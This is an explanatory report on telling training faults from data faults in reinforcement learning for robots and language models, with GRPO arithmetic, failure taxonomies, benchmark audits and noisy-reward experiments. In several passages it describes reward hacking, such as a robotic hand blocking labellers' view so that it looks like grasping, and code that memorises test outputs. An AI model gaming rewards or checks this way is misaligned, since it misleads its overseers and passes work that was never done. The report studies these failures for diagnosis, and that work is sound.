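# Training failures and data failures in reinforcement learning, and why they are hard to tell apart

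## How a reinforcement-learning system learns, and where faults can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have long used the method for board games, video games and robots, and developers now also use it to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. When a system trained this way misbehaves, its developers have to work out whether the training or the data went wrong. This is fairly easy in most of machine learning, but often not in reinforcement learning, because of how the system learns.

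A warehouse robot might be trained to carry a box to a loading bay. Each image from its camera is an observation. A neural network turns the latest image into an action, such as a speed for each wheel, and this rule for choosing actions is the policy. The environment is everything that responds to the robot's actions, including the floor, the shelves and the box. A scale in the bay outputs 1 if the box arrives within two minutes and 0 if it doesn't, and that number is the reward. One recorded attempt, with its observations, actions and reward, is a rollout, often called a trajectory.

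In the standard notation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the policy is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The state is the true situation, and an observation may show only part of it: the camera cannot show a pallet behind a shelf. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

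where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A common way to raise J is the policy gradient. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm works out how to adjust the network so that each action it took becomes more probable, then multiplies that adjustment by the action's advantage: how much better things turned out than some baseline, such as the average. A negative advantage makes the action less probable. At no point does the robot receive the correct wheel speeds. It gets a score, and the algorithm has to infer from many scores which actions deserved the credit.

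A language model fits the same scheme. The prompt is the first observation, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is a rollout.

### Two ways to reward a language model

Because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the environment supplies no reward, and a human overseer picks the better of two short segments of behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as four phases that repeat. The current policy produces rollouts, a labeller compares pairs of them, a second network called the reward model learns to predict the labeller's choices, and the policy then trains against the reward model's scores. Reward-model training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model,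 under which the chance that a labeller prefers segment A to segment B is 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R is the total reward of each segment. The labeller can also be a model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an earlier model judge pairs of answers for helpfulness, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough margin.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a fixed reward (10 in its experiments) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions whose constraints a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other domains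 where automatic checking works, including code, formal logic, factual questions and games. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) points out that a verifiable reward depends on both an annotation, meaning the stored reference such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and a verifier, the program that compares the output with it. If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect verifier will mark correct answers wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* overlooks this when it claims that RLVR can fail only through solutions that pass the check without being correct.

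### The policy makes its own data

In supervised learning, developers collect a dataset of inputs and desired outputs before training starts, and the model then learns to reproduce the outputs. Even if training goes badly, the dataset doesn't change, so an engineer who suspects a bad label can open the file and check.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), also from DeepSeek, describes supervised and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each change to the model is an average over a data source. Each output contributes the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the data source is a file of selected examples and the coefficient is always 1. In the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek uses, only the questions come from a file. The policy being trained generates the answers, and the coefficient depends on the reward. Training therefore changes the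 policy that produces its own training data.

DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or roughly 5.3 million answers in total. People supplied the questions and reference answers, but the model generated all the worked solutions it learned from.

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* gives some idea of how much it matters which policy generates the training data. A small model (1.3 billion parameters) was trained on correct model-generated answers to mathematics problems. Two versions used the same questions and the same test for correctness, but one drew all its answers from the starting model, while the other drew them from the model as it stood at that point in training. Early on, the two scored about the same on two benchmarks, since a barely trained model generates much the same answers as the original. Later, the version with fresh answers scored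 clearly higher.

The same loop can reinforce faults as well as improvements. Suppose the scale in the loading bay sometimes reports 1 when the robot merely bumps into it. A few rollouts receive false rewards, the next update makes bumping slightly more common, and the next batch contains more bumps and more false rewards. An engineer who opens the logs a week later finds thousands of recordings of a robot ramming a scale. These logs are bad training data, but the training produced them. Data and training are therefore harder to separate here than in supervised learning, where the data affects the training but the training doesn't change the data.

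How tight the loop is depends on where the learner gets its rollouts. Levine and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In online learning in the strict sense, the current policy collects fresh rollouts, the algorithm updates the policy from them, and the new policy collects the next batch.
- With a replay buffer, the system stores its experience and learns from a mixture that many earlier versions of the policy produced. In practice the buffer is often a sliding window that discards the oldest material, as *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. Such methods still count as online, because the policy keeps adding to the buffer.
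- In offline learning, the algorithm works from a fixed log that some other policy recorded (a human driver, perhaps, or last year's software) and never touches the environment until training is over.

In offline learning, the policy learns from a fixed log and doesn't affect the data it is trained on. In that respect, it is closer to supervised learning. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* recommends it partly as a way to study how well an algorithm exploits experience without also testing how well it explores. But the learner cannot find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, as Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. If the human drivers never took the left-hand aisle, the log holds no evidence about it, and the policy may still choose it.

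Real systems don't always fit these categories. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training software generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each successive update. By the last batch, the policy had already been updated 15 times since it generated the answers.

### From rewards to updates: the GRPO formula

Much of the recent work on language models uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each question the policy generates a group of answers, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

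Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token receives its answer's advantage, so the update makes the whole correct answer more likely, including any clumsy or mistaken steps, and the three wrong answers less likely.

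Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 0 or 1, this rule's update for one question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the contrast between the average correct and the average incorrect answer. A group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers therefore gets the largest multiplier, 0.5, and a group whose rewards are all equal gives no update. Since the formula would divide by zero when all rewards are equal, implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a tiny constant to the denominator.

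Because each advantage depends on the whole group, one wrong mark affects every answer in it. Suppose the second answer in the example was correct but the verifier marked it wrong. The rewards should have been 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. With the wrong mark, the same calculation, done correctly, gives the second answer −0.58 instead of 1, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution. The update also reinforces the first answer too strongly and discourages the two wrong answers too weakly.

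### Seven places where a fault can enter

DeepSeek divides its training software into four modules: one generates answers, one runs the reward model, one applies rule-based checks and one updates the policy. Someone also has to prepare the tasks beforehand and run the finished model afterwards. Faults can enter at seven points in this process.

1. The tasks. Developers choose what the policy practises on, and the choice leaves gaps. DeepSeek's set of 26,000 mathematics questions contains no proofs, because checking a proof automatically is difficult. A set may also contain tasks that are impossible, far too easy, or unlike anything that users will ask.

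2. The rollout software. This is the machinery that runs the policy and records its attempts. It imposes limits, such as a maximum answer length: when DeepSeek doubled the limit for R1-Zero from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, both performance and answer length jumped. In *Tulu 3*, an answer that hits the limit before it is finished incurs a penalty of 10, as large as the reward for being right. Rollouts also often come from different machines than the ones that do the learning, so they can be stale by the time the learner uses them. And the two sides have to agree on the probability that the policy gave each token, since the update uses the ratio between the old and new probabilities. *Tulu 3* warns that a large enough disagreement could cancel the update altogether.

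3. The observations. A dirty lens or a delayed image gives the robot's policy a false picture of the warehouse. For a language model the equivalent is a garbled prompt, a missing file or a wrong result from a tool. Bug-fixing tasks supply a description of the problem along with the faulty code, and if the description omits a requirement, the policy has no way to take it into account.

4. The annotations. Answer keys contain mistakes, labellers disagree, and a problem may have several valid answers of which the key lists one. Sometimes the developers have to manufacture the annotations. The programming sites from which DeepSeek took many of its coding problems don't publish their tests, so it had a model write programs that generate test cases. It then used known correct submissions to throw out invalid cases, and known incorrect ones to select the cases that catch errors.

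5. The verifier or reward model. A verifier may extract the wrong number from an answer, or treat two ways of writing the same expression as different. Weak unit tests let broken code through. A reward model has a further weakness, which comes from the loop: it learned from the outputs of an earlier policy. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, and it tries retraining the reward model as it goes, with 10% of the older data mixed in.

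6. The update rule. Here the algorithm turns rewards into changes to the network, and a handful of settings decide how large those changes may be. One of them, the clip ratio, caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. DeepSeek found that setting it too low discards the learning signal for many tokens and makes the model worse, while setting it too high can make training unstable.

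7. The serving software. Once training is over, a separate set of programs usually runs the policy for its users, and a bug there can spoil the outputs of a model that learned exactly what it should have.

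## What makes a failure a training failure or a data failure

A list of places where faults can enter doesn't show which fault caused a particular failure. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses a distinction from safety engineering between failures and errors. A failure is an event in which the system doesn't perform its expected function, and an error, which engineers also call a fault, is a standing condition that may lead to a failure. A wrong entry in an answer key is an error. It can sit in the file for months and do no harm. The failure happens later, when the trained model gives a user a wrong answer. Calling this a data failure is a causal claim that the model would have answered correctly if the key had been correct.

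Researchers have proposed several ways to sort the causes of failure. They disagree most about whether to group the reward with training or with data.

### How researchers have drawn the line

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues what can go wrong with general-purpose AI. An appendix proposes a taxonomy that includes a branch for technical failures, with two headings for supervised and unsupervised systems. "Data quality" covers biased training data, and "Training performance" covers poor accuracy, poor reliability and a lack of robustness, for instance when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

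For reinforcement learning, the heading "training design (reward signal)" replaces data quality. It covers training that gives the system an incentive to behave badly. The other heading is still training performance, which includes both goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal after training with a correct reward) and reward hacking (earning high reward without doing the intended task).

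The reinforcement-learning half has no heading for data, so a robot with a dirty lens or a mathematics model with a wrong answer key has no obvious place in it. It is also unclear where the reward belongs. Gipiškis and colleagues sum up both halves as "quality of data or input signal, and training performance", which seems to group the reward with the data, although their own heading makes it part of the training design. They also warn that a lack of transparency can make it hard to tell which type of technical failure lies behind a risk, and that several factors often combine to cause it. They see no obviously best way to sort risk sources and consider a complete list more important than a well-organised one. That is reasonable for a checklist, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between relabelling thousands of questions and rewriting the reward.

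An older and much-cited scheme starts from the designer. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, ask where in the process things went wrong, and illustrate their answers with an office-cleaning robot:

- The designer specified the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision.
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to evaluate it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
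- The objective is right, but the training data are insufficient or poorly curated, or the model isn't expressive enough. Habits that the robot learned in offices may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues add a test for a wrong objective, which is whether maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This test separates faults in the reward from faults in the data. They also classify reward hacking as a problem of the objective, whereas Gipiškis and colleagues classify it as a problem of training performance. For this report, the weakness of Amodei and colleagues' scheme is that it puts poor data and a weak model in the same category.

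In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the problems of RLHF into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They count a problem as a reward-model problem if it arises even with high-quality human feedback, and as a policy problem if it arises even when the learned reward accurately reflects human evaluations.

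This scheme is more precise, but it no longer treats reward and data as opposites. Because the reward model learns from labels, careless labelling and bad generalisation from good labels can produce the same wrong reward. The stages also don't stay separate when the reward model and the policy learn together. If the reward model scores a feature too highly, the policy produces more of it, and the feature takes up more of the next batch of feedback. Features that it scores too low disappear from the batch. Eventually the labellers may have no real alternatives left to compare, so their feedback can't correct the error.

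Casper and colleagues describe a case that each scheme would label differently. Labellers used flat images to judge a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as moving towards it. Casper and colleagues classify this as a problem with human feedback, because the labellers lacked information. Under Amodei and colleagues' categories, it would be reward hacking, and so a wrong objective. Gipiškis and colleagues would also call it reward hacking, but they would count it as poor training performance.

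Software engineers who study bugs have drawn the line differently. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) sorts 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, found in 761 forum posts and bug reports, into 11 types. The researchers merged these with an existing taxonomy of deep-learning faults, after removing its categories for training data because a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own information. Three of the 19 practitioners they surveyed brought up the formulation of the problem, including the reward function, but the researchers considered this not directly related to program faults. Their taxonomy therefore omits both data quality and reward design, which makes it a poor fit for a language model that trains on a file of questions and answer keys, though it may have suited the game-playing agents of the time. A later taxonomy,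 *muPRL* (2024), has a category for the reward function, separate from the one for the training process.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the most comprehensive collection of AI risks, gathers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies their causes by who acted (a human or an AI), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. It doesn't distinguish training failures from data failures, so a wrong label and a badly chosen reward would probably get the same classification: human, unintentional, before deployment.

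### A definition by intervention

None of these schemes includes a procedure for settling a disputed case. This reference therefore uses a working definition of its own: **a failure belongs to the side whose correction removes it while the other side stays as it was.**

The data side consists of the tasks, the observations, the stored annotations and preference labels, and any experience logged before training began. The training side consists of the rule that turns outputs into rewards, the software that generates rollouts, and the update rule. The software that serves the finished model belongs to neither side.

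In symbols, let S(d, t) be the system's success rate, where d is 1 if the engineers have corrected the data and 0 if they haven't, and t is the same for the training. Let θ be the success rate below which they call the result a failure. Starting from a failing system, with S(0, 0) below θ, there are five possible verdicts:

- It is a data failure if S(1, 0) reaches θ and S(0, 1) doesn't.
- It is a training failure if S(0, 1) reaches θ and S(1, 0) doesn't.
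- It is a joint failure if only S(1, 1) reaches θ.
- Either correction is enough if S(1, 0) and S(0, 1) both reach θ.
- If none of the three reaches θ, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in a network that is too small or in the serving software.

This approach has a precedent outside reinforcement learning. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns them into 500 candidate sentences, and a reranker picks one. The system captioned a picture without a blender "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had wrongly listed a blender, though with a fairly low score. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence even though it ranked only 108th among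 the 500 (*Feature Interactions on Steroids*, 2021).

Nobody could tell by looking which component had caused a bad caption, so Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one component at a time. They fed each corrected output back into the system and had workers judge the new captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. The figure rose to 68.0% with a corrected detector, 59.3% with a corrected language model, 73.6% with a corrected reranker and 86.9% with all three. The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

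The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so the corrections were nearly independent across the whole set, though they sometimes interacted in individual captions. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When the workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person.

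The crowdworkers could correct a caption component without retraining anything, but in reinforcement learning a corrected reward has no effect until the policy trains on it, and the retrained policy then generates different rollouts. If "the data" included those rollouts, changing the reward would also change the data. The definition therefore keeps fixed only what the developers supply and lets the rollouts change. By this rule, the recordings of the warehouse robot ramming the scale aren't a data fault, because if an engineer deleted them, the robot would produce more.

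Zhu and Kang changed the data and the learner separately in an experiment on translating questions into database queries. They found that 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, a public dataset, needed correcting. They trained five base models with GRPO on the original examples and again on the corrected ones. Accuracy was between 5.7% and 12.1% higher with the corrected data, depending on the model. They also trained on the faulty data with a variant of GRPO built to compensate for noisy rewards, but it brought no consistent improvement, and one model did significantly worse. The models therefore lost that accuracy because of faults in the data. Zhu and Kang scored all the models on a test set of 498 items, 161 of which others had already corrected. Leaving those errors in could have distorted the comparison.

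### When both sides are faulty

Suppose that the warehouse robot suffers from two faults at once. The scale in the loading bay often reports a delivery when the robot merely bumps into it, which is a reward fault. Many of the training orders also give the robot the wrong box number, which is a data fault. The engineers train the robot four times, once for each combination, and count how often it delivers the right box in a separate test with correct orders and a human checker. The numbers are invented:

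| | Faulty reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty data** | 40% | 60% |
| **Corrected data** | 42% | 85% |

The value of each correction depends on whether the engineers have already made the other one. Correcting the data adds 2 points while the reward is faulty (42 − 40) and 25 points once the reward is corrected (85 − 60). Correcting the reward adds 20 points with faulty data (60 − 40) and 43 points with corrected data (85 − 42).

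If the two corrections worked independently, making both would give 40 + 2 + 20 = 62%. The actual result is 85%. The difference is what statisticians call the interaction:

S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) − S(0, 1) + S(0, 0) = 85 − 42 − 60 + 40 = 23 points.

While the robot can earn its reward by bumping the scale, it doesn't need a box, so it matters little which box the order names. Once the scale rewards only the right box, the robot has to rely on the orders, and the wrong numbers in them limit how well it can do.

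In this way a reward fault can hide a data fault. A team that starts by cleaning up the orders sees a gain of 2 points, which may be no larger than the difference between two training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The team concludes that the orders were fine and goes back to the cheaper, uncorrected ones. Later it repairs the scale and gets stuck at 60%, but by then everyone believes the first test ruled out the data. The team would have to repeat that test after repairing the reward, which is easy to forget when the first result was negative.

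Of the total gain of 45 points, correct data alone account for 2, a correct reward alone accounts for 20, and the other 23 appear only when both are correct. Splitting the 23 equally gives 13.5 points to the data and 31.5 to the reward, but the equal split is a convention that no measurement could confirm.

The diagnosis also depends on the threshold θ, even when the four numbers stay the same. If the warehouse needs 80%, neither correction is enough on its own and the failure is joint. If it needs only 55%, correcting the reward is enough but correcting the data isn't, so it is a training failure. If it needs 90%, both corrections together aren't enough. Two engineers may therefore disagree about the cause of a failure because they have different thresholds in mind.

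### Which side the reward belongs to

Under the definition, the stored answer key, tests or preference labels are part of the data, and the rule that computes a reward from them is part of the training.

Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 1/2. In one training run, the answer key wrongly lists 1/3. In another, the key is right, but the verifier compares answers character by character and rejects "0.5". The logs look the same because in both runs the policy gives a correct answer and receives a reward of 0. Correcting the key fixes the first run without any change to the verifier, so that is a data failure. In the second run, the key is already correct and the engineers have to repair the verifier, so that is a training failure.

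Zhu and Kang found both faults when they re-examined a dataset of mathematical answers that earlier researchers had marked as incorrect. The original key left out valid answers for 9.0% of the problems. A weak checker had also failed to recognise correct answers in a different format, and they removed 16.4% of the dataset because of the two faults combined. They regard verifier errors as often fixable engineering issues and annotation errors as the persistent bottleneck. That seems right in terms of effort, because one repair to a verifier applies to every problem, while somebody has to correct an answer key entry by entry.

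A bad preference label can come from a fault in the data or in the reward's design. Casper and colleagues point out that labellers are often paid per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners. If a tired labeller picks the worse of two answers, the fault is in the data, because a careful colleague can correct the label under the same instructions. But suppose the instructions read "choose the answer that looks more thorough", and careful labellers therefore keep choosing long answers full of padding. Relabelling doesn't help, because other careful labellers will choose the same answers. The developers have to rewrite the instructions, which determine what the reward measures, so the fault is in the reward's design.

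New instructions also lead to new labels, but this change in the data is a consequence of the correction, just as a corrected reward changes the rollouts. Better labellers can fix careless labels but not faulty instructions. Casper and colleagues list careless labels and the choice of instructions together as problems of human feedback, and as of 2023 they knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions affects the result.

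A reward model trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong reward function, because many different functions may fit the same comparisons. When this happens, relabelling the same pairs changes nothing, and the failure is again a training failure.

Failures involving unit tests are harder to classify. Suppose a coding model has to write a function that sorts a list, none of the tests contains a repeated number, and the model learns to write code that drops duplicates. Zhu and Kang count insufficient test coverage as an annotation error. Someone following Amodei and colleagues could equally say that "pass these tests" was the wrong objective, because it allowed an easy solution that didn't do what the designer intended.

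If the engineers add tests with repeated numbers, keep the rule that code earns 1 for passing every test, and retrain the model, the broken code stops earning reward, so the fault was in the data. It would be a training failure if the model had instead learned to recognise the test inputs and return memorised outputs. It could memorise the new tests too, so the engineers would have to change how the model earns its reward, for instance by checking the code in some other way. The two failures look alike because bad code passes the tests in both.

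### Two objections

One objection is that many failures have more than one remedy. Nikanjam and colleagues describe a programmer whose agent was stuck at a low reward in CartPole, a standard exercise where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent always took the action with the highest score from its network, so it gathered too little information. The accepted answer on the forum was to add random actions, with a probability that starts near 1 and halves every 30 attempts. But a log of varied attempts from another source might also have helped, so it is unclear whether this was a training failure or a lack of data.

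Whether a failure is a training failure or a data failure depends on what counts as a correction. A correction makes a part what it was supposed to be, while a workaround changes one part to compensate for a fault in another. The learning method needed exploration and the program left it out, so adding it is a correction and the failure is a training failure. Supplying a log would be a workaround, because nobody was supposed to supply one. Likewise, a failure caused by wrong answer keys would be a data failure even if someone found an algorithm that learned perfectly well from them, because the keys would still be wrong.

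Workarounds can also make a correction look harmful. Nushi and colleagues note that when engineers have tuned one component to suppress an earlier component's errors, fixing the earlier component may cause new failures. Similarly, if engineers have adjusted their training to cope with bad labels, performance may fall when they switch to good ones, so a drop doesn't show that the bad labels were correct.

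In some cases, though, either correction is enough. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of action. Evaluators always value type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's, even though the evaluators' own values for B average 4.

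More attentive evaluators would solve the problem, because they would prefer B every time. Asking the inattentive evaluators for numerical ratings would also solve it, because 4 is more than 1. The labels are faulty, and so is the reward design, which discards how much better one action is than another. A table for such a case might show 40%, 80%, 80% and 85%, with an interaction of −35 points. The definition does not identify a single cause, and it shouldn't, so the developers can choose whichever correction is cheaper.

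The other objection is that nobody can correct data without knowing what correct data would be. This causes little trouble for database queries. In Zhu and Kang's project, one researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it independently, and they had only two conflicts to resolve across all 600 examples. For preferences, Casper and colleagues cite studies in which labellers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since it is easier to check a proposed correction than to judge two answers from scratch, but the gap is large. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from attentive people who want different things, in which case neither label is wrong until the developers decide what they want. Casper and colleagues observe that current methods treat such disagreement as noise,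 so the majority's preference prevails.

The definition therefore works only relative to a specification, and the same system can have a data failure under one specification and a training failure under another. Suppose a bank trains a customer-service assistant on labels that favour detailed answers, but uses a reward rule that subtracts points for length, and the answers are an awkward compromise. If the bank wanted short answers, the labels are wrong and it has a data failure. If it wanted detailed answers, the labels are right and the length penalty is a training failure. If it never decided, its engineers can test all four combinations of labels and reward rule and still not know which one is correct.

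## Data failures: wrong labels, faulty observations and missing experience

The tasks, the annotations, the observations and the experience logged before training can all be faulty, and these faults do different kinds of damage. An impossible task mostly wastes computation, whereas a wrong answer key can train the policy to give a specific wrong answer. A gap in the logged experience may do no harm unless the learning algorithm is unsuitable.

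### Unsolvable and ambiguous tasks

Some of the clearest evidence on broken tasks comes from benchmarks for coding models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the issue is resolved and the rest of the code still works.

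In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many faults still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

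The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require details the description never mentions. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. For example, one mathematics task is based on a repair that fixed three separate issues, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

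OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and deliberately chose ones that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict,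 because OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions, which a model can easily pass.

Models pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests are one likely reason, and contamination is another. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. The leaked solution made up for the unfair test, so the score revealed neither data fault.

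SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are test sets, so their faults distort a model's measured performance without changing the model. But training tasks of the same form, with an issue, some code and a set of hidden tests, can have the same faults, which then affect what the model learns.

If the tests reject every possible answer, all the rewards in a group are 0 and GRPO makes no update, so the computation is wasted. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Rate or Fate?*, from a mathematical model of this kind of training, that a policy learns nothing from a task it never solves. An engineer can't tell from the rewards alone whether such a task is impossible or merely too hard for the current policy, since the rewards are all 0 in both cases.

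Ambiguous tasks can do more harm. Suppose a description has two reasonable readings, the tests accept only one, and one answer in a group of eight happens to follow the accepted reading. GRPO reinforces that answer and pushes the policy away from the other seven, although all eight were reasonable. After many tasks like the one with `get_annotation`, a policy might learn to add functions that nobody asked for, in case a hidden test requires them.

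### Wrong annotations

Suppose that a grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and sometimes makes mistakes. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong answer earns a. The expected gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

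With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.3, so J = 0.5. Right answers still earn more, but the gap is half what it should be. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, right answers earn 0.5 and wrong answers 0.6, so J = −0.1. An algorithm that successfully raises the expected reward will now make the model worse. At J = 0, the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

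The arithmetic is the same for mistakes by the verifier, although those count as training faults.

Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers J/σ. If p is the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, then a share q = 1 − b − Jp of all its answers earns a reward, and σ is the square root of q(1 − q). In the simplest version of their model, p changes over training at the rate

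dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. When J is negative, they take over, and at J = 0 the policy only drifts at random. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how fast training goes but not where it ends up, as long as J stays above zero. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards.

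Their equation suggests this is a little optimistic. When half the answers are wrong, a run with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 progresses about 50% as fast as a run with perfect rewards, but when only 10% are wrong, it progresses about 35% as fast. With perfect rewards, σ shrinks as the answers improve, which amplifies the remaining signal, but noise prevents most of that shrinking.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the graders' verdicts at chosen rates and trained for 1,410 steps. They repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them at the first attempt.

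| False positives (a) | False negatives (b) | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved in every setting with a positive J, hardly changed at J = 0 and lost nearly all its ability at J = −0.1, so the effect of training changed sign where the formula predicts.

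That last drop is larger than the equation predicts. With J at −0.1, the model should get worse no more than a tenth as fast as a model with perfect rewards improves, but it lost 12.6 points while the model with perfect rewards gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a deteriorating model writes longer answers that run into the length limit, and the training software gives all of those a reward of 0. This would add false negatives and push J further down.

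None of the noisy runs caught up within 1,410 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether they eventually would, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the long run.

Of the two settings with J = 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse, by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues relate this to their prediction for late training, but that prediction favours the setting with only false positives. The start of training explains the gap better. The untrained model gets about 87% of its answers wrong, so a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives most of its rewards to wrong answers. A grader that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, but all of them go to correct answers. For a question of that difficulty, J/σ is roughly 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives.

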